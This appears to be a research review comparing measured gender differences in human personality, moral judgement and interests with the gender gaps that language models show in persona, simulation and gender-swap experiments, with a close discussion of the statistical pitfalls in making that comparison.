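Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and substituting *U* into the second line gives *N*. Suppose women reject harm in 85% of the first kind of dilemma and 60% of the second, while men reject it in 75% and 50%. *U* is 25% for both. *N* is 0.60/0.75, or 80%, for women and 0.50/0.75, or 67%, for men. In this example, women and men care equally about consequences, and the whole gap in their answers comes from how strongly they object to causing harm.

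Friesdorf and colleagues found that women were ahead by 0.57 on the inclination to follow the norm, and men by only 0.10 on the inclination to weigh consequences. A model could therefore match the human gap of 0.52 in answers but explain it wrongly, by describing women as worse at reasoning about outcomes.

The table shows these results alongside those of another meta-analysis, *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), which combined 19 studies of how readily people notice moral issues in a situation.

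| What the studies measured | Size of *d* | Who scored higher | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care reasoning | 0.28 | Women | Jaffee and Hyde |
| Justice reasoning | 0.19 | Men | Jaffee and Hyde |
| Moral sensitivity | 0.25 | Women | *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* |
| Preference for the utilitarian answer | 0.52 | Men | Friesdorf and colleagues |
| Inclination to follow the norm against harm | 0.57 | Women | Friesdorf and colleagues |
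| Inclination to weigh consequences | 0.10 | Men | Friesdorf and colleagues |

Other studies measure *moral foundations*, the broad concerns that people say matter to them, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020) found that women consistently put more weight than men on care, fairness and purity. In its main sample of 348,660 people, the gap was 0.45 for care, 0.17 for fairness and 0.20 for purity, with almost no gap for loyalty or authority. In a second sample of 11,969, the gap for care was 0.27. These figures come from *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026), which lists results from six samples but doesn't label the unit.

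Some studies report gender differences as correlations or similar coefficients, which are roughly half the size of *d* when the groups are equal in size. Mistaking one for *d* would therefore roughly halve the baseline. For example, Zakharin and Bates found a standardised coefficient of .17 for care among Americans, with women scoring higher. If they standardised sex as well as the scores, as is usual, that corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35.

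Even a well-studied baseline can be unsettled, as the findings on authority show. Liu and colleagues' male personas put more weight on authority than their female ones. Atari and colleagues found no such difference between men and women in their main sample, so against that baseline the personas show a gender difference that people don't. But Zakharin and Bates, who used a newer questionnaire, found that men scored higher on authority, with coefficients of .13 in the United States and .06 in Britain. Against those figures, the personas' difference is in the right direction, and the remaining question is whether it is too large.

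### The same trait in different countries

Lee and Ashton (2020) collected answers to the HEXACO personality questionnaire from 347,192 people in 48 countries. The largest gender gap was in emotionality (fearfulness, anxiety, dependence on others and sentimentality), where women scored higher by an average of 0.84. Researchers who audit models have since used these data as a baseline.

The gap averaged 0.84 but ranged from 0.41 in Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. The distributions for women and men overlap by 84% in Korea and 55% in Argentina. A model that reproduced the average everywhere would double the difference among Koreans and understate it by almost a third among Argentines. When someone asks a question in English without naming a country, it is not obvious which of the 48 figures the answer should match.

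Gender gaps on other questionnaires also vary, though less in absolute terms. In *Personality traits across countries*, women scored higher than men on neuroticism in all 22 countries, by 0.10 to 0.54, and higher on agreeableness by 0.22 to 0.68. Gaps on moral dilemmas vary similarly. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, men gave more utilitarian answers than women, by 0.49 in a Western sample and 0.24 in a Russian one. The women in the two samples did not differ, so the wider Western gap came from the men.

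Researchers have mostly found larger gender differences in personality in countries where women and men have more equal opportunities, contrary to what many people expect. *Sex differences in personality are larger in gender equal countries* reports a correlation of .69 between a country's overall personality gap and its score on an index of gender equality. Atari and colleagues found the same tendency in moral judgement. But the pattern doesn't hold for every personality trait. The review *Linking gender differences with gender equality* describes larger gaps in agreeableness in more equal countries but no such link for neuroticism.

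One explanation for the larger gaps measured in more equal countries is that people there follow their own inclinations more freely, or drift towards traditional roles. Another is that questionnaire answers depend on whom people compare themselves with. A woman asked whether she worries a lot may compare herself with other women. If everyone compared themselves only with their own sex, a questionnaire would show no gap, however large the real one was. If they instead used a standard halfway between the average for their own sex and the average for everyone, a real gap of 4 points would appear as 2. So if people in less equal countries compare themselves with their own sex more often, questionnaires will understate the gaps there more.

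Researchers can reduce the problem by telling participants whom to compare themselves with. In one study that Eagly and Revelle reanalysed, participants rated themselves against the general population of women and men in their culture. Scored tests avoid the problem entirely, because whom people compare themselves with doesn't affect how many answers they get right. Herlitz and colleagues cite a study of 53 nations in which gender gaps on two spatial tests were also larger in more equal countries. Own-sex comparisons can't explain that result, though they may still account for part of the pattern in personality.

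### What people say and what they do

Most personality baselines are self-reports, and the size of a gap can depend heavily on who does the reporting. Hyde gives the example of indirect aggression, such as spreading rumours or excluding someone from a group. Girls scored higher by 0.45 when researchers observed the children, 0.19 when other children rated them, 0.13 when teachers did, and 0.02 when they rated themselves. The right baseline depends on the model's task. The 0.45 gap is the better comparison if the model is predicting behaviour in a playground, and the 0.02 gap is better if it is filling in a questionnaire as a 12-year-old girl.

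Observed behaviour has problems too, because people behave differently when they know somebody is watching. Women smiled more than men by 0.46 standard deviations when they knew they were being watched, and by 0.19 when they didn't. Men helped strangers more than women did by 0.74 when there were onlookers, but there was almost no difference without them. A gap can also reverse depending on who people are with. Men interrupted more in conversations between strangers, by 0.17, but women interrupted more among friends, by 0.14.

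Hyde describes an experiment by Lightdale and Prentice in which students played a video game that let them drop bombs. Half of them wore large name tags and answered personal questions first. In that group, the men dropped 31.1 bombs on average and the women 26.8. In the other half, who stayed anonymous, both sexes dropped more bombs on average and the usual gap disappeared. The women dropped 41.1 and the men 36.8, a difference that was not statistically significant.

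Gender differences also vary with age, which is a problem because the field relies heavily on college students. Boys and men reported higher self-esteem than girls and women by 0.16 at ages 7 to 10, 0.33 at ages 15 to 18, and 0.10 at ages 23 to 59. A researcher who compared a model's 40-year-old personas with a study of 15- to 18-year-olds would be using a baseline about three times as large as the right one.

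*d* describes only the distance between averages. Hyde reports that the variance of men's mathematics scores was 1.05 to 1.25 times that of women's, and that boys led by an average of *d* = 0.16 in large national samples of adolescents. If the true variance ratio is 1.2, 4.7% of boys and 2.3% of girls score more than two of the girls' standard deviations above the girls' average, a ratio of about 2 to 1. With equal variances, the ratio would be 1.4 to 1. A model asked about top mathematics students could therefore accurately give a more lopsided answer than the difference in averages alone would justify. Most variance ratios are close to 1, so this matters mainly for questions about extremes.

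### Missing studies and old studies

A meta-analysis can only average the studies that reviewers find. If journals mostly publish positive results, or researchers mention gender only when it makes a difference, the average gender difference will be too large, a problem called *publication bias*.

Publication bias can exaggerate a difference greatly when studies are small. Suppose the real difference is 0.2 and many teams each test 50 women and 50 men. Their results will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A result has to be about 0.4 or more to be statistically significant, and only one team in six will get one that large. If only those teams publish, the average published difference will be about 0.5, two and a half times the real one. A meta-analysis of their articles would still look precise and consistent.

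One check for publication bias is to compare studies that appeared in different formats, such as journal articles and dissertations. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* found no detectable difference in results between formats. This is mildly reassuring, but with only 19 studies the test could detect only a strong bias. Large national surveys are better protection because their organisers publish the results whatever they show, and Hyde used them where she could. Very large online samples also avoid the problem of small studies, but their participants chose to visit a website about morality or personality, and the women who do so may differ from other women in ways that the men don't differ from other men.

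Baselines also go out of date. Oliver and Hyde (1993), in *Gender differences in sexuality*, combined 177 sources and found that many gaps had narrowed between the 1960s and the 1980s. One gap in career interests has been steadier. A meta-analysis of questionnaires published between 1964 and 2007 found that men preferred working with things over people more than women did, by 0.93, and a survey from 2005 to 2014 put the gap at 1.01. But Eagly and Revelle report that for "conventional" interests, such as structured office work, women were ahead by 0.33 in the first and men by 0.23 in the second. The reversal may be real, or it may have arisen because the later survey used only one questionnaire while the earlier analysis combined 47.

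The date of the human baseline is a particular difficulty for language models because their training text spans many decades. A model might reproduce a gap that was accurate in 1975, and comparing it with a current baseline would show that the gap is wrong now but not that it was once accurate.

### What the questions measure

Even a recent and unbiased average can reflect the wording of a questionnaire. Older studies of moral foundations generally found that women scored higher than men on purity. Zakharin and Bates used a new questionnaire and found no difference in the United States or Britain. They point out that the older questionnaire included items about disgust, which the new one dropped, and that women tend to be more easily disgusted. Women did answer the older questionnaire differently from men, but the gap may have had little to do with moral purity.

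They also found that many people's scores for care were close to the maximum. This *ceiling effect* can shrink the measured gap between women and men, because the questionnaire can't record differences in care among people who all give the top answer.

Psychologists test for one version of the problem by checking whether a questionnaire has *measurement invariance*, meaning that people with the same level of a trait can be expected to give the same answers whatever their sex. If men were less willing than equally anxious women to agree with "I sometimes cry from worry", that item would exaggerate the gender difference in anxiety. Researchers can find such items because they show a larger gender gap than expected from answers to the rest of the questionnaire. According to *Weak associations between personality and contraceptive choice*, a short German version of the HEXACO personality questionnaire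 passed a test of measurement invariance for gender.

Passing the test is good evidence that no single question is distorting the result, but weaker evidence against distortions that all the questions share. If men understated their anxiety to the same degree on every question, no question would stand out, and the test would count the whole shift as a real difference. A pass therefore doesn't settle the choice between "what you see is what you get" and "we're all equal".

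Almost all of these figures also divide people into only two groups, women and men. Herlitz and colleagues excluded 20 people whose legal sex had changed since birth, and put the share of people whose gender identity differs from their sex at birth at 0.5% to 0.6%. Such small numbers hardly affect the average for women or men, but the two-group division leaves researchers almost nothing to compare with a model's output when a persona prompt specifies a nonbinary person. Eagly and Revelle also note that few studies examine how gender combines with race, sexuality or age.

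### Size and cause

A meta-analysis estimates the size of a difference but does not identify its cause. Eagly and Revelle deliberately take no position on causes, and they expect some readers to see cultural influence in their figures and others to see evolutionary influence.

*Are many sex/gender differences really power differences?* (2024) compared meta-analyses of gender differences with experiments that gave some participants power over others. The two sets of results matched closely in direction, and men tended to resemble the participants who had been given power. If unequal power produces part of a gender gap, the gap should shrink as power becomes more equal. Social role theory makes a similar prediction about unequal roles. The evidence is indirect, however, because different causes can change behaviour in the same direction.

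Herlitz and colleagues' data on occupations suggest that psychological differences and other influences can both matter. The researchers estimated the kind of job people would have if women and men had identical scores on all thirteen measures. A man with the average man's profile would work in an occupation that is 43% female, and a woman with the same profile would work in one that is 52% female. Giving either of them the average woman's profile instead raised the share of women by 9 to 10 points. These are associations, so they can't show whether interests led people into their jobs or the jobs shaped their interests. Still, a model that predicted different careers for a man and a woman with the same abilities, personality and interests could be matching a real pattern, though the thirteen measures would not explain why the pattern exists.

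## How model answers compare with measured human differences

A model's gender gap can match the human gap, amplify it or suppress it. It can also be an *invention*, which here means that people show no gap or the opposite one. Which of these four results researchers find can depend on how they measure the gap, as it does for the personality ratings that Choi and colleagues collected.

### Ratings of a newly hired stranger

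In January 2026, researchers tested three American models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three from East Asia. The East Asian models were DeepSeek's reasoning model from China, HyperCLOVA X from Korea, and Syn-Pro, which a Korean and a Japanese company built for the Japanese market. Each model was told only the sex of a newly hired "Candidate A" and rated statements such as "She worries about little things" in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers shuffled the statements and the meanings of the rating numbers on every run, so 5 might mean "agree" in one run and "strongly disagree" in the next. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model and language 400 times for each sex, producing 1.92 million ratings in total.

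Emotionality showed by far the largest gaps. On the other five traits, *d* rarely exceeded 0.5. The table gives *d* for emotionality, and positive numbers mean higher ratings for the woman. The human figures are Lee and Ashton's for the United States, Korea, Japan and Hong Kong, with Hong Kong standing in for mainland China.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, rating themselves | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
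| Claude | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The 24 model results range from 0.06 to 2.04. This range is two and a half times as wide as the range across the 48 countries, which runs from 0.41 in Korea to 1.19 in Argentina. The highest result, from Claude in Korean, is five times the Korean baseline, while Gemini's result in English is slightly below the American baseline. Seven results are higher than Argentina's, all from Claude or GPT, and ten are lower than Korea's, all from the East Asian models.

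Choi and colleagues emphasise that the American models exaggerate gender differences more in other languages than in English. The gap in the three American models' answers hardly depends on the language, averaging 1.35 in English and 1.24 in the other languages. The models seem to exaggerate more in those languages because Koreans, Japanese and Hong Kongers report smaller differences than Americans. This fits one of the explanations that Choi and colleagues offer, that a model learns associations between gender and personality from English text and applies them in every language.

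They also call the test strict, because people tend to rely less on stereotypes when they know something about a person's competence, and every prompt stated that Candidate A had got the job. But without prompts that left out the hiring decision, the experiment can't show whether including it made the gap smaller. Getting a job is also weak evidence of traits covered by the emotionality statements, such as whether someone cries when other people cry.

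Two results fall close to their baseline, both in Japanese. Emotionality has four parts, and the parts tell the two models apart.

| | People in Japan | Syn-Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearfulness | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Anxiety | 0.14 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Dependence | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Sentimentality | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Emotionality as a whole | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Syn-Pro's total gap is about right only because it overstates the gap in sentimentality and understates the gap in fearfulness and anxiety, and these errors offset each other. Choi and colleagues call this *reorganization* and warn that anyone auditing only the totals would judge the model well calibrated. DeepSeek did better, since all four parts of its gap match the Japanese figures within the margin of error. Its answers did not match the human figures in Chinese, its main language, where it showed almost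 no gap.

Changing the language also changed which statements produced the gap. When the researchers ranked the 16 emotionality statements by the size of Claude's gap, the English and Korean rankings correlated at only .26, compared with .59 for GPT. Differences in the questionnaire's wording may explain some of this. One English statement describes the candidate as very fearful of physical danger, while the official Korean version says the candidate gets more frightened than other people. The statement ranked sixth for Claude in English and second in Korean, perhaps because comparing the candidate with other people leads the model to compare the sexes.

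All of these figures compare ratings of a stranger with people's descriptions of themselves. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but defend the comparison, arguing that both use the same statements and that sex differences in self-reports and observers' reports correspond closely. People given the same prompt about Candidate A would provide a better human baseline. Without one, nobody can say whether Claude stereotypes a Korean candidate more than a Korean manager would.

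### Dividing by the wrong spread

A more serious problem is that the denominator of *d* for these models is the spread across 400 runs of the same prompt, instead of the spread across people.

Suppose women average 3.4 on a five-point scale and men 3.1, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. The human *d* is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A model that gives the same two averages, but varies by only 0.15 from run to run, has a *d* of 0.3/0.15, or 2. Both of its averages are right, but the difference appears four times as large. If it answered 3.4 and 3.1 every time, its spread would be zero and its *d* infinite.

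In Korean, Claude's ratings averaged 3.22 for the woman and 2.81 for the man, a gap of 0.41 points with a run-to-run spread of 0.20. In English the gap was also 0.41 points, but the spread was 0.28. The effect size *d* is the gap divided by the spread, so it rose from 1.49 in English to 2.04 in Korean only because Claude's ratings varied less from run to run.

Choi and colleagues don't report how much people's scores vary, so the table below recalculates some of their results using an assumed human standard deviation of 0.6 points instead of the run-to-run spread.

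| | Gap in points | Run-to-run spread | *d* from runs | *d* with a spread of 0.6 | People's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, English | 0.41 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Claude, Korean | 0.41 | 0.20 | 2.04 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| GPT, English | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| GPT, Korean | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gemini, English | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Syn-Pro, Japanese | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

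Several conclusions change. In English, Claude and GPT now understate the American difference instead of exaggerating it, and Gemini, which had looked nearly accurate, shows less than a third of it. In Korean, GPT now matches the Korean difference instead of more than doubling it, while Claude still exaggerates it, but by a factor of 1.7 rather than 5.

The standard deviation of 0.6 is only an assumption, but the conclusion about Korean doesn't depend on that exact value. Claude's gap in Korean exceeds the human one unless Koreans' scores have a standard deviation of at least a full point, which would be very large for an average of 16 answers on a five-point scale. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Claude exaggerates the difference in Korean. In English, Claude's gap exceeds the human one only if Americans' scores have a standard deviation below about 0.42 points, so determining whether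 it exaggerates there requires looking up the actual figure.

Choi and colleagues checked their results in raw points. The American models' average gap is 5.4 times that of the East Asian models in *d* and about 4.1 times in points. This is good evidence that the two groups of models differ, but it doesn't fix the problem with comparing models to people, because it only compares models with each other.

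Adding up answers to many statements makes the problem worse. Claude's *d* in Korean averages about 0.71 on single statements (range 0.44 to 1.03) but is 2.04 on the total of all 16. By the formula for composites in the previous section, this increase implies that the answers within a run correlate at only about .06. People's answers correlate more than that, because someone who worries about little things is also likely to worry while waiting for important news. If Claude's answers had correlated at .25, the same gaps on single statements would have given a total *d* of 1.3.

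### Predicting an average and simulating a population

How much a model's answers ought to vary depends on the task. Someone who wants a best guess about Candidate A, and knows only the candidate's sex, should want the group average every time, because variation from run to run would only add error. The right test for this task is whether the gap is correct in points or, equivalently, when divided by the *human* standard deviation.

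A market researcher who simulates 1,000 women needs the answers to vary as much as real women's do, as well as to show the right average gap between women and men. If all 1,000 give the average woman's answer, the sample contains no especially anxious or calm women, and it hides how much women and men overlap.

Current models are bad at reproducing how much people's answers vary. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 play each of 2,012 real Singaporeans 30 times, using 14 facts about each person, including gender, and answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics. Its averages were off by about 0.4 human standard deviations, which is moderately good, but its answers had only about 24% of the human spread. The study did not examine gender gaps. If a model had that little spread within each gender but matched the human gender gap exactly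 in points, its *d* would be about four times too large.

The same lack of variety can also hide a gender gap. On eight of the 27 questions, including whether theft or taking bribes is ever justifiable, virtually every simulated Singaporean gave the same answer, so no gap could appear even if real women and men disagree.

Simulated respondents need to reproduce how a person's answers to different questions are related, as well as the spread of answers to each question. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six models on 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They measured how far real respondents were from the most similar simulated respondent, and divided this by how far they were from the most similar other real respondent. They used the distance that 95% of respondents fall within, so the score reflects the people whom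 the simulation represents worst. A score of 1 means that the simulated respondents are as good as a second sample of real ones. The models scored between 1.20 and 1.37.

A crude method scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, better than every model in the main test. It drew each answer at random from the real answers to that question, ignoring the person's other answers. It had an unfair advantage because those real answers came from the same people it was meant to resemble. But when the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the real distribution on every question, the scores were still between 1.13 and 1.23. A model could therefore match the gender gap on every question and still get the gap in the total wrong.

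A model may also attach one expectation to a label and ignore most of the other information it is given about a person. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested this with country labels, using two small open models, 30 European countries and 42 survey questions. When the models were given only a person's age, birth year and gender, their country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a typical correlation of −0.03. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52. Further personal details brought no consistent gain, and the models could barely tell individuals within a country apart in any condition. A simple average of neighbouring countries, which used no language model, came closer to the real levels than the models did.

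"Woman" and "man" may work as labels in the same way, but the study did not test that. Wang also found that the models ranked countries backwards on some questions when the answer scale had only numbers, and that describing the endpoints in words fixed this. When a model's gender gap is the reverse of the one measured in people, the cause could also be something as simple as the format of the answer scale.

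### Musical taste and personality

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, found all four outcomes in a single survey. They wrote a persona prompt for each of 9,249 people who had answered an American arts survey in 2012, giving the person's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural home, and told the models that the year was 2012. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 then answered for each person, 60 times in all, whether that person liked each of 17 kinds of music.

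The table shows how many percentage points more likely women were than men to like each genre, after the researchers adjusted for the other characteristics. The figures for simulated people combine results from the three models.

| Genre | Real people | Simulated people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals | +10.7 | +56.0 | Amplification |
| Pop | +8.3 | +41.1 | Amplification |
| Classical | +3.2 | +15.7 | Amplification |
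| Gospel | +9.7 | +9.4 | Match |
| Country | +5.4 | +0.8 | Suppression |
| Folk | +0.3 | +8.5 | Invention |
| Reggae | +1.5 | −2.1 | Invention (reversed) |

These gaps are in percentage points, so low variation between runs can't inflate them the way it inflates *d*. A model that always gives each group's more likely answer can still exaggerate them. If 55% of women and 45% of men choose an answer, the model would choose it every time for women and never for men, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

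Ma and colleagues call the result a caricature, because the models enlarged the gaps that fit a stereotype and dropped those that complicate it. Their best example is country music, which women like more than men do. That gap almost disappeared among the simulated people. But the simulated people also liked far too much music in general. About 44% of real people said they liked country, compared with 74% to 77% of simulated ones, which left less room for a gap between men and women. The three models matched the gender gap for gospel, but they greatly overestimated how many people like it, at 76% to 89% compared with 26% of real people.

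In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) used real people's writing instead of a persona prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 Facebook posts from each of 1,000 users and asked the models to rate each user on the Big Five personality traits, without stating the user's gender. The models' ratings correlated at about .29 on average with the users' own answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire.

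Peters and Matz report *t* statistics, which measure how clearly a difference stands out from chance. Their sample had 631 women and 369 men, so multiplying *t* by √(1/631 + 1/369) gives *d*. A dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant, which in this sample means a *d* below about 0.13. Women scored higher in every case shown.

| Trait | Self-reports | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
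| Agreeableness | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Neuroticism | 0.43 | – | – |
| Extraversion | – | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | – | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Openness | – | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Here the denominator is nearly sound because the ratings vary across 1,000 different people. The models' ratings showed a gap in agreeableness about six times the real one, no gap in neuroticism, where the real gap was largest, and three gaps that don't exist in the human data. The missing gap in neuroticism is hard to explain if models simply reproduce stereotypes, since "women worry more" is a very familiar one. Perhaps people who worry, or women in particular, don't show it in their Facebook posts.

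When Peters and Matz removed the average difference between women and men from the ratings, the correlation with self-reports hardly changed. This suggests that the models detected real differences between individuals, rather than just guessing each user's gender and rating accordingly, but also added a difference between the sexes that the questionnaires don't show. Women may write more warmly online than equally agreeable men, and the models may have mistaken this difference in writing style for a difference in character. Or the questionnaire may understate the real gap, since the users rated themselves. Ratings by Facebook friends could have helped to settle this, but Peters and Matz had them for only 68 users.

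### Emotions and economic choices

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, short descriptions of 7,586 real events, such as a serious argument with a loved one. The descriptions came from about 3,000 people in 37 countries. The researchers asked the models what emotion a man or a woman would mainly feel in each event. Across three wordings of the prompt, the models answered "anger" 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and "sadness" 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. They also chose pride more often for men, and joy and fear more often for women.

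The people who described the events had also said what they felt. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared these reports with the answers of one of the models, Llama 2 13B, which they limited to the seven emotions in the data. They give the share of events where people felt anger that the model labelled "anger", and the share of its "anger" labels that were correct. Dividing the first share by the second shows how often the model used a label compared with how often people reported that emotion.

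| Label | When answering as a man | When answering as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.8 times too often | 0.6 times as often as it should |
| Sadness | about right | 2.1 times too often |

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the model follows stereotypes rather than women's and men's actual experience. That is correct for these events, and the result counts as invention. But the people who collected the events asked every respondent for an occasion of each of seven emotions, so women and men reported each emotion about equally often by design. The data can show that the model mislabels events that made women angry, but not how often women and men get angry in ordinary life, so they can't serve as a baseline for the general claim that men are angrier.

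Two features of the experiment probably enlarged the gap. The prompts told the models to stay true to their assigned identity, which encourages answers that depend on gender. The researchers also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so a slight lean towards sadness for women would come out as sadness in every case. The models still attributed anger to women in more than half of the events where they attributed it to men.

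Economic games produced much smaller gaps. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The model played as Joseph (he/him) or Kelly (she/her). Its average offers stayed between 46% and 48% in every pairing. As a responder, its minimum acceptable offer was slightly higher when it played a man (1.52 units) than when it played a woman (1.46). Corazzini and colleagues call the gender effects modest but significant, but they report no significance test for them in the main text, and a difference of 0.06 units could easily be noise.

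A second model, Qwen 2.5, chose between gambles and certain payments. Corazzini and colleagues used its choices to estimate *loss aversion*, which is how many times more heavily a loss weighs than an equal gain. The usual human figure is about 2.25. Qwen's was 1.54 without a persona. Giving it a name and pronouns lowered the figure to 0.80, with no difference between the male persona, Joseph, and the female persona, Kelly.

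The missing gender gap could match human behavior or suppress a real difference, and human studies don't settle which. Some find that women are more averse to risk and loss, and others find hardly any difference. The estimates also look a little suspicious, because three of them were identical for both genders, at exactly 0.800, 0.600 and 0.700. Round numbers like these can appear when a fitting program stops at a preset limit. If that happened here, Joseph and Kelly could have gambled differently without the difference appearing in these estimates.

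## What happens when only the gender changes and the facts stay the same

In a *gender-swap test*, a researcher writes a prompt about a man, makes a copy in which the man becomes a woman, and compares the model's two answers. The people in the two prompts have done the same things, whatever women and men are like on average. The test therefore doesn't require reliable data on real women and men, which nobody has for many of the gaps described so far.

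### What a swap can rule out

Suppose a user writes "I shoved my partner during an argument" and asks a model how serious this is, from 1 to 10. The model answers 7 when the user is a man with a girlfriend, and 5 when the user is a woman with a boyfriend. Even if men shove their partners more often than women do, that alone can't justify the extra 2 points. Those rates help to estimate whether someone has shoved a partner, but both users have already said they did.

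But the prompt leaves things out. Men are usually stronger, so a man's shove is more likely to injure someone, and a rating of seriousness can reasonably take likely injury into account. On this reading the model applies one standard to both users and makes two different guesses about harm. If *H* is the harm and the rating depends only on how much harm to expect, then

$$\text{gap} = E[H \mid \text{text, man}] - E[H \mid \text{text, woman}]$$

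where *E* stands for the expected amount. Once the text states the harm, both terms equal the stated amount and the gap should be zero.

The researcher can test the reply by adding "My partner was not hurt" to both prompts and asking again. If the two ratings are now equal, the gap came from what the model inferred about injuries. If the man's rating is still 2 points higher, injuries don't explain the gap. A defender of the model then has to name another missing fact, such as how frightened the partner was, and the researcher can add that to both prompts too.

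A correct guess about a missing fact may still be a bad reason to treat someone differently. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) cites the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a rule that had let member states allow different insurance premiums for women and men. The court did so even though the rule applied only where accurate statistics showed that sex mattered to the risk.

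Changing only the gender is also difficult. In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) tried swapping only the main character's gender in a story about a date. This made the pair a same-sex couple, and the models' explanations then focused on homosexuality. The researchers solved that problem by swapping the partner's gender as well, but this meant changing the gender of two people instead of one.

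### Violence to prevent a catastrophe

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 whether it is acceptable to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Over 50 runs, the average was 3.34 for harassing a man and exactly 1 for harassing a woman. The average for sacrificing one person, whose sex wasn't specified, was 3.61, so GPT-4 rated harassing a woman as far less acceptable than sacrificing a person.

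The gap was similar for abuse and much smaller for torture. It was widest when the question named both people. GPT-4 gave ratings between 6 and 7 when Amanda used violence against Adam to prevent the apocalypse, and between 1 and 2 when Andrew used it against Anna. But the bias did not appear when Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations.

Two years later, in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten newer models from nine companies the abuse and torture questions, 50 times each. The table shows average agreement for seven of the models.

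| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

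Wherever the gap was significant, the models rated violence against the man as more acceptable, but the size of the gap varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 almost completely rejected both acts against a woman and mostly accepted both against a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully endorsed everything except abusing a woman, while Claude Fable 5, from the same company, stayed near the middle of the scale throughout.

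DeepSeek's identical ratings are weak evidence of equal treatment. It answered 7, the top of the scale, to every question, so it could not have rated the man's case higher. Identical ratings from Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot are also weak evidence, because both answered 1 every time and could not have rated either case lower.

Missing facts may explain some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gaps. "Abuse a woman" suggests domestic or sexual violence more readily than "abuse a man" does, so the model may have rated two different acts. "Torture" doesn't have this association, and Claude's ratings for it were equal, although both were at the top of the scale. This difference in associations doesn't explain GPT-5.5's gap of more than 4 points for torture. A prompt that named the exact act and injury would be a better test than either word.

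Some models also declined to answer, but only when the victim was a woman. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of 50 questions about abusing a woman and none about abusing a man. The averages exclude these refusals, so they probably understate how differently the model handled the two cases.

Havinga ran a more thorough version on six *decision models*, which are language models that pick one of several options for software to act on and report each option's probability. He used ten wordings, four acts (insulting, harassing, abusing and torturing) and five threats, including a pandemic and a kidnapped child. In all 120 combinations of model, act and threat, the average rating was higher for harming the man. The smallest gap was 0.03 points. For harassment under the nuclear threat, Perplexity's model had a gap of 2.76 points, compared with 2.34 for GPT-4 in the original study.

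When Havinga removed the threat, the gaps for harassment, abuse and torture shrank to between −0.02 and 0.22 points, perhaps because without a threat there is little justification for doing these things to anyone. The Amanda and Adam result also did not replicate, with a contrast of 4.65 points in GPT-4 but between 0.00 and 0.88 in the six decision models. GPT-4 answered in a chat and the decision models chose from a list, so the difference may be due to the format as well as the models.

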